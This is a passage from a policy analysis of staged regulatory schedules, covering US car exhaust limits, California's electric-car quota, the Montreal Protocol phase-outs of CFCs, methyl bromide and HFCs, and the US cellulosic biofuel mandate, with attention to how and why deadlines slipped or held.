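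He chose a middle course. Nationally, 1975 cars had to meet interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, which he expected most models to reach without a catalyst. In California, which buys about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set limits of 0.9 and 9.0, so that every conventional car sold there would need a catalyst. Each manufacturer would have to learn to mass-produce catalysts, but a fault in the process would stop only part of the industry. This also limited the damage to the leader, because the laggards had to fit catalysts too.

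Honda's CVCC engine (for "compound vortex controlled combustion") could meet the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a catalyst, because it burned fuel more completely. It lights a small amount of fuel-rich mixture in a side chamber, and the flame then spreads into a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. Ruckelshaus accepted that engines of this kind could comply, but also that the industry could not switch to them in time for more than a fraction of 1975 sales. Honda's engine still made it hard to claim that the limits were impossible, and Ruckelshaus expected sales in California to give other companies a reason to follow.

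Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, called the decision "capitulation to the domestic auto industry, pure and simple", as TIME reported, while carmakers protested that the interim limits were too tough. The figures only partly support Nader's charge. The national interim limits achieved about 86 percent of the cut from an uncontrolled car that the final limits required for both pollutants, and they did so in the original year. However, most of that cut was already in force by 1974, and the interim limits achieved a little over half of the cut that remained.

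### Oil, acid and the last delays

In July 1973 EPA used the same clause to move the nitrogen oxide limit from 1976 to 1977. That October, Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States. Controls on nitrogen oxides reduced fuel economy, so the whole schedule became an obvious target. *Clean Air Act Amendments* (Cole, 1974), a White House memorandum written in March, calls the Clean Air Act "the major and pervasive energy-constraining law" and proposes keeping the interim limits for two more years.

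Congress partly gave way in the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of June 1974, which moved the final hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977 and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978, and let EPA postpone the first two by another year. Pedersen (1974) stresses that Congress extended the date but retained the final standards. At least in principle, a legislature under pressure could delay limits without weakening them.

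The next excuse for delay was a side effect of the catalyst. In March 1975 EPA's new head, Russell Train, granted the extra year for 1977 cars, citing a finding that the converter, as it burned the other pollutants, could also turn sulphur in the fuel into a mist of sulphuric acid. He mentioned neither energy nor the recession, though according to TIME's *Environment*, meeting the final limits would have added another $445 to the price of a car. In a fact sheet of June 1975, the White House gave the same health risk, together with fuel economy, as grounds for a longer delay (White House, 1975).

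After that, the argument was mostly about how long to delay the limits. The administration and the three biggest carmakers wanted to wait until the 1982 models, and the companies promised 40 percent better mileage in return. The Wall Street Journal's *Panel in House Sets Compromise On Car Exhaust* reported that a House subcommittee preferred 1980 and that the limits had already been delayed three times. On 11 September 1975 White House staff met Chrysler, General Motors, Ford and American Motors in turn to learn how a suspension of two, three or five years would affect each company. The resulting memorandum, *Meeting with Automotive Representatives on Emission Standards* (Gorog, 1975), doesn't list keeping the existing dates among the options.

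Congress failed to agree on a new timetable in 1976. By August 1977 carmakers were about to build 1978 models that they could not legally sell. The shutdown that Leventhal had thought implausible was weeks away, and Congress amended the law, as Muskie had predicted. It kept the limit of 0.41 grams for hydrocarbons, starting in 1980. It set the carbon monoxide limit at 7.0 grams for 1980 and 3.4 grams from 1981, with waivers of up to two years for some models. For nitrogen oxides it set a limit of 1.0 gram from 1981 and made 0.4 grams a research goal. Congress restored the 0.4-gram limit only in 1990, for new cars from 1994.

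| Pollutant (grams per mile) | Uncontrolled car | Final limit and original model year | National interim limit in 1975 | Model year when the final limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 1981, for some models 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | phased in from 1994 to 1996 |

### Did the slipping deadlines still force the technology?

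The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits the 1970 law, despite the delays, with the invention of the 1975 catalyst and the 1981 three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides. It cites a study of the same law, *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005), on the conditions under which technology-forcing works.

Patents support the Academies' view. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, compared patents on emission controls with the federal standards enacted between 1970 and 1998. They found that both carmakers and their component suppliers responded to the standards with more advanced technology. An earlier article, *Forcing technological change* (Lee, Veloso and colleagues, 2010), examines how the two groups organised research beyond their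 usual abilities under considerable uncertainty. The suppliers' response matters because catalyst companies had nothing to sell unless the limits held, while carmakers could hope to escape the cost of a catalyst.

Patents can't show how much more the industry would have invented under firm dates. Investment is better evidence of whether companies believed in the schedule. According to the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works record, by April 1973 the carmakers applying for relief had made every long-term commitment to factories and tools needed to fit catalysts to all their 1975 cars, skipping much of their usual testing to do so. They did this after EPA refused relief in 1972 and while they were fighting the refusal in court, so they must have thought the limits might well hold. The refusal rested on poor predictions and didn't survive review, but it kept the industry investing for most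 of a year.

Those investments still mattered after the deadline. Almost all carmakers fitted catalysts to 1975 models, a much larger share than Ruckelshaus had meant to require. The oil shock probably helped, because a catalyst cleans the exhaust after combustion, which lets engineers tune the engine to save fuel. So the pressure, helped by some luck, worked for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but it worked much less well for nitrogen oxides, where the final limit came 18 years late.

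### California's quota for electric cars

California adopted its own schedule in September 1990. CARB required that 2 percent of the cars large manufacturers sold in the state in 1998 have no exhaust emissions, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. At that time only battery cars qualified. The aim was to reduce ordinary air pollution, and cutting greenhouse gases became an aim later. CARB also planned to review the programme every two years, according to Collantes's *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, so carmakers knew from the start when they could next ask for changes.

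CARB made the first big change in 1996, when it dropped the stages for 1998 and 2001 but kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. A panel of battery experts had advised it that the better batteries in development would not be ready for 1998, and that the available ones gave too little range for their price. In exchange for the change, the large carmakers agreed to put a limited number of advanced battery cars on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars outside California too. *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), a CARB fact sheet, describes the 1996 change as removing the "ramp up" years. That was a loss for a technology-forcing schedule, because the small early stages would have shown how well the cars sold before the large one took effect.

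In 1998 CARB began to change which cars counted toward the quota. Carmakers could fill up to 6 of the 10 percentage points with extremely clean petrol cars, each worth part of a credit. A battery car could earn several credits if it had a long range. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars a year in California and owes 10,000 credits. It earns 6,000 with clean petrol cars. If each long-range battery car earns four credits, the company can earn the other 4,000 by selling 1,000 of them. It then meets its 10 percent quota, though only 1 percent of the cars it sells are electric.

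A second battery panel reported in 2000 that advanced batteries would stay expensive even in mass production, so an electric car would cost considerably more than a comparable petrol car. CARB voted unanimously to keep the quota. But the board was worried about cost, demand and the lack of cars to buy, so it told its staff to propose changes, according to CARB's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. The revised rule of January 2001 required between 4,450 and 15,450 electric cars from 2003, depending on the types each company chose, as Automotive Fleet's *CARB Holds Firm to its Zero-Emission Vehicle Rules* (2001) reported. Carmakers also had to supply 100,000 other very clean vehicles, so only about 4 to 13 percent of the vehicles that satisfied the "zero-emission" rule in its first year would have been electric.

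Even the 2001 version did not take effect on time. General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and a group of dealers sued in federal court. To make compliance easier, CARB had started to give hybrid cars credit based partly on their fuel efficiency. This gave the companies their best argument against the whole quota, because only the federal government may regulate fuel economy. In June 2002 a judge in Fresno barred CARB from enforcing the 2001 version for 2003 and 2004 models.

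In 2003 CARB rewrote the rule to remove the link to fuel efficiency and restart the programme in 2005, and the companies dropped their suits. A new option let a carmaker meet its obligation for pure zero-emission cars through 2008 by building its share of about 250 fuel-cell cars industry-wide. The 2004 fact sheet states that "the underlying goal, however, never changed". That is fair as a statement of intent, but a carmaker planning a factory needs to know how many cars it must build and by when, and both had changed four times in eight years.

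### How much the quota achieved

Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) concludes that the technology advanced more slowly than regulators expected in 1990, although the quota may have prompted GM's EV1, a battery car that drivers could lease from 1996. GM had shown a prototype in January 1990, eight months before CARB adopted the rule, so the car at least partly influenced the rule. Electric cars passed 10 percent of Californian sales only around 2021. Zero-emission cars reached 29.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Daily Bruin (2025), as buyers rushed to use a federal tax credit before it expired. By then the lithium-ion battery, much of whose early development was for laptops and telephones, had improved the economics of electric cars.

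The quota can more plausibly be credited with the clean petrol car. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) records Honda as the first company to meet California's "ultra-low" standard, with its 1998 Accord, and the "super-ultra-low" standard, with its 2000 Accord. The ultra-low standard belonged to the same 1990 programme as the quota. CARB added the stricter standard in 1998, the year it introduced the partial credits, and those credits gave carmakers a further reason to sell such cars. According to *The fit and misfit of technological capability responses to vehicle emission regulation*, manufacturers readily accepted the low-emission rules because they could meet them by improving established engines, but resisted the battery-car rules because those cars lay outside their expertise. Newcomers such as Tesla also earned income by selling credits, which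 gave at least one car company a reason to defend the programme.

### Congress against the 2035 rule

In 2022 California returned to a simple rising percentage, requiring 35 percent of cars to be zero-emission in model year 2026 and 100 percent in 2035. This time the revision came from outside the state. Federal law generally bars states from setting their own car standards, but EPA must waive the ban for California unless one of three limited grounds for refusal applies. EPA has waived it more than 50 times since the 1960s, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*. It granted the waiver for the 2035 rule in December 2024, weeks before the presidency changed hands.

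In 2025 both houses of Congress voted to cancel the waiver under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn a recent agency rule and bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both said that such waivers are orders, which the act does not cover. President Trump signed the resolution on 12 June 2025, and California sued. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* calls the phase-out "undone for now". The state still enforces its earlier standards, which have become more important as the federal government has dismantled its own climate rules for cars.

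A year later EPA tried to remove the earlier standards in the same way. On 12 June 2026 it sent Congress four older waivers, the first from 2009, and described them as rules. California sued again, and on 2 September a federal judge in Washington blocked the move. If the administration won, California would be barred indefinitely from regulating exhaust emissions, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). In October the state asked the court to void EPA's action permanently (Chiem, 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*). Two weeks later the administration urged an appeals court to lift the block, arguing that the judge had intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

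So the courts have protected the old standards for now but have not restored the new schedule. A carmaker deciding in 2026 what to build for 2030 has to guess the outcome of lawsuits and at least one presidential election.

### A legislature's numbers against an agency's reviews

These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that a schedule set by statute holds better than one an agency can change itself. Under the 1970 law, EPA could delay the limits by only one year, so each longer delay needed a vote in Congress. Two of the three original limits lasted through seven years of lobbying and eventually took effect. CARB could change its electric-car quota by a vote of its own board and had promised to reconsider it every two years. Its final rule was very different from the first.

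But CARB's task was also much harder. A catalyst cost $57 and went into cars that people were going to buy anyway. A battery cost thousands of dollars, and the quota required customers to choose a car with less range. If the California legislature had fixed the quotas of 2, 5 and 10 percent in statute, carmakers would probably have prepared more seriously. But the batteries of 1998 would still have been poor, and the legislature would have faced the same choice as Congress in August 1977. Of the exhaust limits that Congress had fixed by statute, the one for nitrogen oxides depended on the least ready technology, and Congress relaxed it.

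One advantage of reviews was that they gave companies early notice. CARB dropped its first stage about two years before it was due, which left companies time to change their plans. Congress settled the 1978 limits when the cars were about to go into production, and Leventhal had feared that such late relief would punish the leader. The drawback of early notice was that carmakers could treat every stage as negotiable.

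Both failed as schedules, since no final exhaust limit and no stage of the quota took effect on its original date. The argument that they still worked as pressure is convincing for the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, because Ruckelshaus replaced the limit he suspended with a strict interim one. Companies that had invested in catalysts could still use them, and the others still had to catch up. But when CARB dropped its stages for 1998 and 2001, it received promises of a limited number of cars, and the pressure to develop batteries largely disappeared.

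That defence also depends on what a schedule is for. The exhaust limits were meant to get a device developed, and a catalyst introduced under a weaker limit still reduces pollution for as long as people drive the car. If a schedule is meant to keep something from being built before a certain date, letting the deadline slip brings no similar benefit.

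## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and factories used them to make foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty with a staged schedule for cutting CFC use. Unlike the American car schedules, this one became stricter after adoption. Within five years, governments had doubled the final cut and set an earlier deadline for it.

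### From half to zero

The 1987 schedule required developed countries to hold CFC consumption (production plus imports minus exports) at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. The last stage would take effect automatically unless the parties cancelled it. According to the original text in EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, cancelling it required a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of the parties' consumption, so a few reluctant governments could not block the cut.

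The negotiators did not yet have proof that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole that British scientists had reported in 1985. Measurements from aircraft in autumn 1987 largely settled the question, and in March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The parties tightened the schedule in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. In London they dropped the 20 percent cut planned for 1993, but agreed to larger cuts from 1995 and a complete phase-out by 2000.

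| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 80 (from July) | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 50 (from July) | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

*CFC consumption allowed in developed countries, as a percentage of 1986 consumption*

Most developed countries stopped on time in 1996, apart from small exempted uses such as asthma inhalers. Russia and some of its neighbours took several years longer. The treaty has now ended 99.5 percent of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is recovering.

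### How the parties could tighten the schedule so quickly

Changing a treaty usually takes years because each government has to ratify the new text. The Montreal Protocol lets the parties skip ratification when they change the limits on a chemical it already covers. Such a change is called an adjustment.

Expert panels report at least once every four years on the ozone layer, the harm from its loss and the available technology. A government can then propose an adjustment, which has to reach the other parties six months before they meet. The parties try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. The original rules, published by the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that administers the treaty), required two-thirds of the votes, from parties representing at least half of total consumption. According to the Secretariat's records, the parties later replaced the consumption condition with separate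 majorities among developing countries and among the rest. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. A government that can't accept it has to leave the whole treaty.

The London adjustments passed on 29 June 1990 and were in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The same meeting agreed an amendment that added new chemicals. Unlike the adjustments, the amendment required ratification, and it came into force only in August 1992.

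Governments could use the procedure to weaken a limit as quickly as to tighten one, so it isn't a commitment device by itself. But it did let them act on new evidence before opposition could form in each national legislature.

The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Without the ban, a country that refused to join could have kept making CFCs and taken customers from those that had stopped. The ban on imports began in 1990, and bans on exports and on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, followed within a few years. Once the United States, Europe and Japan had joined, a country outside the treaty had few places to buy or sell CFCs.

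The threat alone was not enough to get developing countries to join the treaty. They used little CFC per person and had done little to cause the problem, but China and India were about to build millions of refrigerators. The treaty gave developing countries roughly ten extra years, so they had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. In London, richer countries also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as the cost of re-equipping a refrigerator factory. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

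The fund depends on donors who renegotiate its budget every three years. The parties agreed on 695 million dollars for 2027 to 2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), down from a record 965 million for the previous three years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the fund would need at least 1.23 billion.

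The technology panel may have mattered as much as the legal devices. Many of its members were engineers from companies that used CFCs, and they had no particular reason to protect CFC producers. When an electronics manufacturer found another way to clean circuit boards, its engineers could tell the panel what the new method cost.

### What the substitutes cost

In 1987, replacing CFCs looked expensive. The main American industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, warned that equipment worth about 135 billion dollars depended on them. Producers expected HFC-134a, the leading replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, to cost three to five times as much as the gas it would replace.

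CFCs made up a small part of the price of the products that contained them. A household refrigerator held perhaps 200 grams of CFC, which cost less than two dollars a kilogram. If that price had risen fivefold, the refrigerator would have cost a dollar or two more, although redesigning the compressor cost more than that.

Many users also found that they didn't need a new gas. Electronics companies switched to water, to a solvent made from orange peel, or to a way of soldering that left nothing to clean off. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal. In 1993, car manufacturers predicted that CFC-free air conditioning would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car. Estimates of the actual cost four years later ranged from $40 to $400.

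The schedule caused some of this fall in costs, because thousands of companies were looking for alternatives at the same time. In the United States, a tax introduced in 1990 also helped. It started at $1.37 a pound, which more than doubled the price of the common CFCs, and rose each year from 1993. The losers were mostly owners of older cars, who paid steep prices for CFC refills after 1996, and some bought from smugglers.

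### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s, when the US government seemed likely to restrict CFCs, and stopped around 1980, when restrictions began to seem less likely. In 1986 it resumed the search and publicly supported an international limit. It thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but it expected nobody to buy them while CFCs were cheaper. Its research budget followed the credibility of regulation fairly closely, as the hold-up models predict.

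DuPont had commercial reasons to want a limit on CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and many companies could make them, so profit margins were thin. Fewer competitors would be able to make the substitutes, which would sell for more. Unlike an American law, an international limit would also bind its European rivals.

Profit doesn't fully explain DuPont's decision, though. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after the NASA-led panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The scientific evidence changed DuPont's position on how far to cut production, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the change affordable.

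After that, producers that had built factories for substitutes had good reason to welcome an earlier end date, because they lost sales every year that cheap CFCs stayed on the market. By late 1993 DuPont was planning to stop making CFCs a year before the deadline, and EPA asked it to continue through 1995 so that car owners wouldn't run short.

### Methyl bromide, the deadline that slipped

Methyl bromide was a harder case under the same treaty. Before planting strawberries or tomatoes, farmers injected this gas into the soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds. No single substitute killed all three. The parties first limited it in 1992, and in 1997 they moved the end date for developed countries forward from 2010 to 2005. American law had set an earlier date, 2001, but Congress postponed it in 1998 to match the treaty. Developing countries had until 2015, so growers in Florida and California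 faced ten years of competition from Mexican farms that could still use the gas.

The 2005 deadline for methyl bromide allowed exemptions for "critical uses". A government had to show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It also had to show that growers were limiting their use and that somebody was making a proper effort to develop and approve substitutes.

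The United States asked for so much methyl bromide that the parties failed to agree in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. There they allowed American users 9,553 tonnes for 2005, or 37 percent of the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes, although some of it had to come from existing stocks. The treaty had limited the whole country's consumption in 2003 and 2004 to 30 percent of that baseline. For American strawberry growers, the phase-out had hardly begun. Developed countries, including Italy, Spain, Israel, Japan and Australia, received about 16,000 tonnes in total, roughly 60 percent of which went to the United States.

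| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes) | Share of US baseline (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37 |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 32 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17 |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8 |
| 2012 | 1,023 | 4 |
| 2013 | 562 | 2.2 |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7 |
| 2015 | 377 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9 |

The exemptions shrank every year and ended after 2016, twelve years past the deadline. EU countries had stopped asking for them after 2008. The exemptions declined steadily partly because governments had to reapply for each year's supply, and a technical committee checked every request and could see what growers elsewhere had managed. Once tomato farmers in Italy had switched, Florida growers had a harder time claiming that switching was impossible. This partly solved the problem in Yao's model of car standards, where the regulator can't tell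 whether an industry tried and failed or barely tried.

The treaty constrained the United States less than it appeared to, because a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2006 that American courts could not enforce the parties' decisions about the size of the exemptions. The decline in exemptions therefore also depended on successive administrations requesting smaller ones.

The phase-out has never covered methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* sets out this exclusion for developing countries. Exporters and port authorities still use roughly 10,000 tonnes a year to kill pests in timber, grain and fruit.

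CFCs and methyl bromide were subject to the same voting rules, trade bans and expert panels, so these can't explain why the CFC deadline moved earlier while the methyl bromide deadline slipped. The difference seems to lie in the substitutes. CFC users had good ones by the early 1990s, and the big producers profited from selling them. The cost of phasing out methyl bromide fell on growers, who had no substitute to sell. The treaty did keep the methyl bromide delay from becoming permanent.

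### HFCs: a cap in law and product dates that moved

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cut HFC consumption by about 80 percent by 2047. Almost all have met their first targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), but these early stages are the cheap ones to meet.

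The United States wrote its own schedule into the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which both parties supported and President Trump signed. The act caps the total HFCs that companies may produce or import, and each company needs tradable allowances for its share. The cap was 90 percent of the baseline in 2022 and 2023 and is 60 percent from 2024 to 2028. It drops to 30 percent in 2029, 20 percent in 2034 and 15 percent in 2036.

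A separate part of the act lets EPA restrict HFCs in particular products, and EPA has changed the dates of these restrictions several times. Its October 2023 rule set limits for more than 40 product categories, mostly starting between 2025 and 2028. Within months, EPA relaxed the deadline for installing home air conditioners. The Trump administration announced a wider reconsideration in March 2025, proposed new dates that October, and adopted them in May 2026 in EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026).

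The limits refer to a gas's global warming potential, which compares its warming effect with that of the same weight of CO2. New supermarket systems were to use gases with a potential below 150 or 300, depending on the system, from 2027. They may now use gases up to 1,400 until 2032, and cold storage warehouses may use gases up to 700 until the same year. Some cooling equipment for chip factories has until 2030 to comply, and contractors may install air conditioners made or imported before 2025 until none are left. EPA says it could revisit the 2032 date too.

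Under the AIM Act, new product rules may take effect only after a year, a delay much like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested. Several companies argued that the delay also had to apply to rules that grant relief. EPA decided that it applies only to rules that add restrictions, and put the relief into force 60 days after publication. As a result, the delay, which was meant to protect companies' plans, did not help companies that had planned to comply.

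The delay angered some companies that had prepared for the original dates. John Hurst, who heads the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, said the government was "rewarding the companies that did not invest" (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). His group fought CFC controls in the 1980s under a different name. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on CO2, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready in time. But this time the buyers had more influence. *Older AC and fridge chemicals amp up climate change* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that supermarket executives stood beside Trump when he announced the change, and that he said he wanted to abolish the product rule.

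The changes did not alter the overall cap. In August 2026 the federal code still listed the same percentages (eCFR, *Phasedown schedule*, 2021), and EPA accepts that it cannot exceed them. Congress set those percentages itself but left the product limits to EPA's discretion. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case against EPA's implementation of the act (Kurt, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*, 2026).

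EPA argues that the easing will not necessarily raise emissions, because the cap limits the total. That is mostly right, but the cap covers gas in bulk, and companies need no allowances for HFCs inside imported equipment. The easing also makes the cap harder to meet. In EPA's own model, demand for new HFCs exceeds the cap around 2029 even under the old product dates, and the later dates add to that demand. HARDI (2026), a trade association of equipment distributors that is suing to restore the earlier dates for commercial refrigeration, says EPA projects that the delays will raise refrigerant prices by 12 to 24 percent by 2029.

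The HFC cap has held through its first cut, but the hard test comes in 2029, when it falls by half. A supermarket that installs an HFC system in 2028 will need refills from a shrinking supply for many years, so it will have a reason to ask Congress to raise the cap.

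## Cellulosic biofuel volumes that the industry could not produce

The ozone treaty moved fastest where companies already had substitutes to sell, but in 2007 the US Congress adopted a staged schedule for cellulosic biofuel, which nobody yet made on a commercial scale. The Energy Independence and Security Act required American transport fuel to contain 0.1 billion gallons of it in 2010, rising each year to 16 billion in 2022. For 2022, EPA required 0.63 billion gallons, about 4 percent of the figure in the act.

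Cellulosic biofuel is made from woody, inedible plant material, such as switchgrass and crop waste. Cellulose is plentiful, but it is much harder to turn into sugar and ferment than corn starch, the source of most American ethanol. The act counts a fuel as cellulosic only if it causes at least 60 percent less greenhouse gas than petrol or diesel. Congress capped corn ethanol's share of the required volume at 15 billion gallons from 2015, so later growth had to come from other fuels, mostly cellulosic ones.

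A 2005 energy act required 0.25 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2013. The 2007 act raised that year's requirement to 1 billion, but the industry produced only 0.0008 billion. The first two columns of figures below draw on the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2023) and EPA's *Renewable Fuel Annual Standards*.

| Year | Statute | EPA's requirement | Production |
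|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 (void after a 2013 ruling) | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 6, later 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | about 190 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 590, later 510 | 510 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | about 670 |

*Cellulosic biofuel, in millions of gallons (ethanol equivalent)*

Refiners and importers of petrol and diesel must buy the fuel. Each gallon of biofuel comes with a tradable credit called a Renewable Identification Number (RIN), and every refiner must hand in enough RINs to match a set percentage of its sales. A refiner that sold a billion gallons owed 5,000 cellulosic RINs at the final 2013 rate of 0.0005 percent, and 4.8 million at the 2023 rate of 0.48 percent.

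### A requirement that follows production

The act required EPA to project, by 30 November each year, how much cellulosic biofuel the industry would produce in the next year, based on an estimate from the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). If the projection was below the statutory volume, EPA had to lower the requirement to match. It could then also lower the wider quotas for advanced biofuel and all renewable fuel by up to the same amount. Because the act itself orders the cellulosic cuts, they are not revisions of the schedule, and the 16-billion-gallon target stayed in the law throughout.

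Whenever EPA makes such a cut, it must also offer waiver credits, which refiners can buy to cover any cellulosic RINs they lack. The act sets the price by formula:

price = the higher of (0.25 × I) and (3.00 × I − G)

where G is the average wholesale price of a gallon of petrol and I adjusts for inflation since the start of 2009. EPA's *Cellulosic Waiver Credit Price Calculation for 2025* (2026) works through a recent year. Consumer prices rose from an index of 211.143 in January 2009 to 314.175 in June 2024, so I is 1.488. Petrol averaged $2.52 in New York, $2.42 on the Gulf Coast and $2.80 in Los Angeles over the twelve months to June 2024, and EPA's weighted average is $2.56. The first option is then $0.37. The second is $4.46 minus $2.56, which comes to $1.91 before rounding, so a waiver credit for 2025 cost $1.91.

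The formula partly protects fuel producers from swings in the oil price. When petrol gets cheaper, their fuel sells for less, but waiver credits become more expensive, which raises the price of RINs after a delay. Waiver credit prices ranged from 42 cents in 2013 to $2.31 in 2022, according to the trade publication Biobased Diesel.

The waiver credit also limits what a producer can earn, since no refiner will pay much more for a RIN than it would cost to comply without one. The limit is somewhat higher than the credit's price because a cellulosic RIN also counts toward the advanced and total quotas, while a waiver credit doesn't. In 2018, cellulosic RINs for the following year traded at about $2.43, when analysts expected a waiver credit for that year to cost $1.77 (Advanced Biofuels USA, *US Cellulosic Waiver Credit Likely to Be $1.77 in 2019*). Refiners cannot trade waiver credits or save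 them for later, and the regulation lets them buy only enough to fill the gap.

### The court rules out hopeful forecasts

EPA at first used its forecasts to encourage the industry. For 2012 it projected 8.65 million gallons (10.45 million in ethanol equivalent), although the EIA expected only 6.9 million. The EIA assumed a new commercial plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while EPA relied on the owners' start-up dates. EPA wrote that it was balancing the uncertainty against the aim of "promoting growth in the industry".

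The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the projection. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Williams (2013) held that a "projected volume" must predict what will actually happen, with a "neutral aim at accuracy". EPA's earlier forecasts weakened its case, since it had projected 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011 and the industry had produced none in either year. The rules allowed refiners to carry a 2010 shortfall into 2011, but there was no cellulosic biofuel to buy that year either.

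The ruling also explains why this schedule differs from the exhaust limits. Courts had often upheld technology-forcing standards, but in those cases the regulated industry had the skill to solve the problem. Williams summed up EPA's approach here as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were the refiners, who faced the pressure while other companies had the expertise and stood to profit.

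After the decision, EPA could still depart from the EIA's figures and use producers' own estimates, as long as it treated those estimates with caution, but it could no longer overestimate production on purpose. This mattered to producers because a requirement slightly above output keeps RINs scarce and their price near the limit. With a neutral forecast, the industry may produce more than refiners need, and the price of RINs can fall.

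Neutral forecasts could still be wrong. In August 2013, with most of the year over, EPA set that year's requirement at 6 million gallons, more than seven times what the industry produced. Refiners' groups petitioned in October, and in May 2014 EPA's *Regulation of Fuels and Fuel Additives* (2014) replaced the figure with actual production. EPA issued the requirements for 2014 and 2015 only in November 2015, and the one for 2014 recorded what producers had already sold.

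### Supply does not mean demand

The second important case concerned the quota for all renewable fuel. A separate waiver lets EPA reduce the statutory volumes if they would severely harm the economy or the environment, or if there is "inadequate domestic supply". EPA first used the supply condition in 2015. Most American engines were not designed for petrol with more than 10 percent ethanol, so refiners could get more ethanol than drivers could use. EPA argued that supply meant the fuel that reaches drivers, which depends partly on how many filling stations sell the stronger blends.

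The same court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected this reading in *Americans for Clean Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017). It held that supply means the fuel available to the refiners, blenders and importers who have to meet the quota. Suppose the quota is 10 million gallons and refiners can get all 10 million, but stations can deliver only 9 million and drivers want only 8 million. EPA would have cut the quota to 8 million, but under the ruling it can't use this waiver to cut the quota at all.

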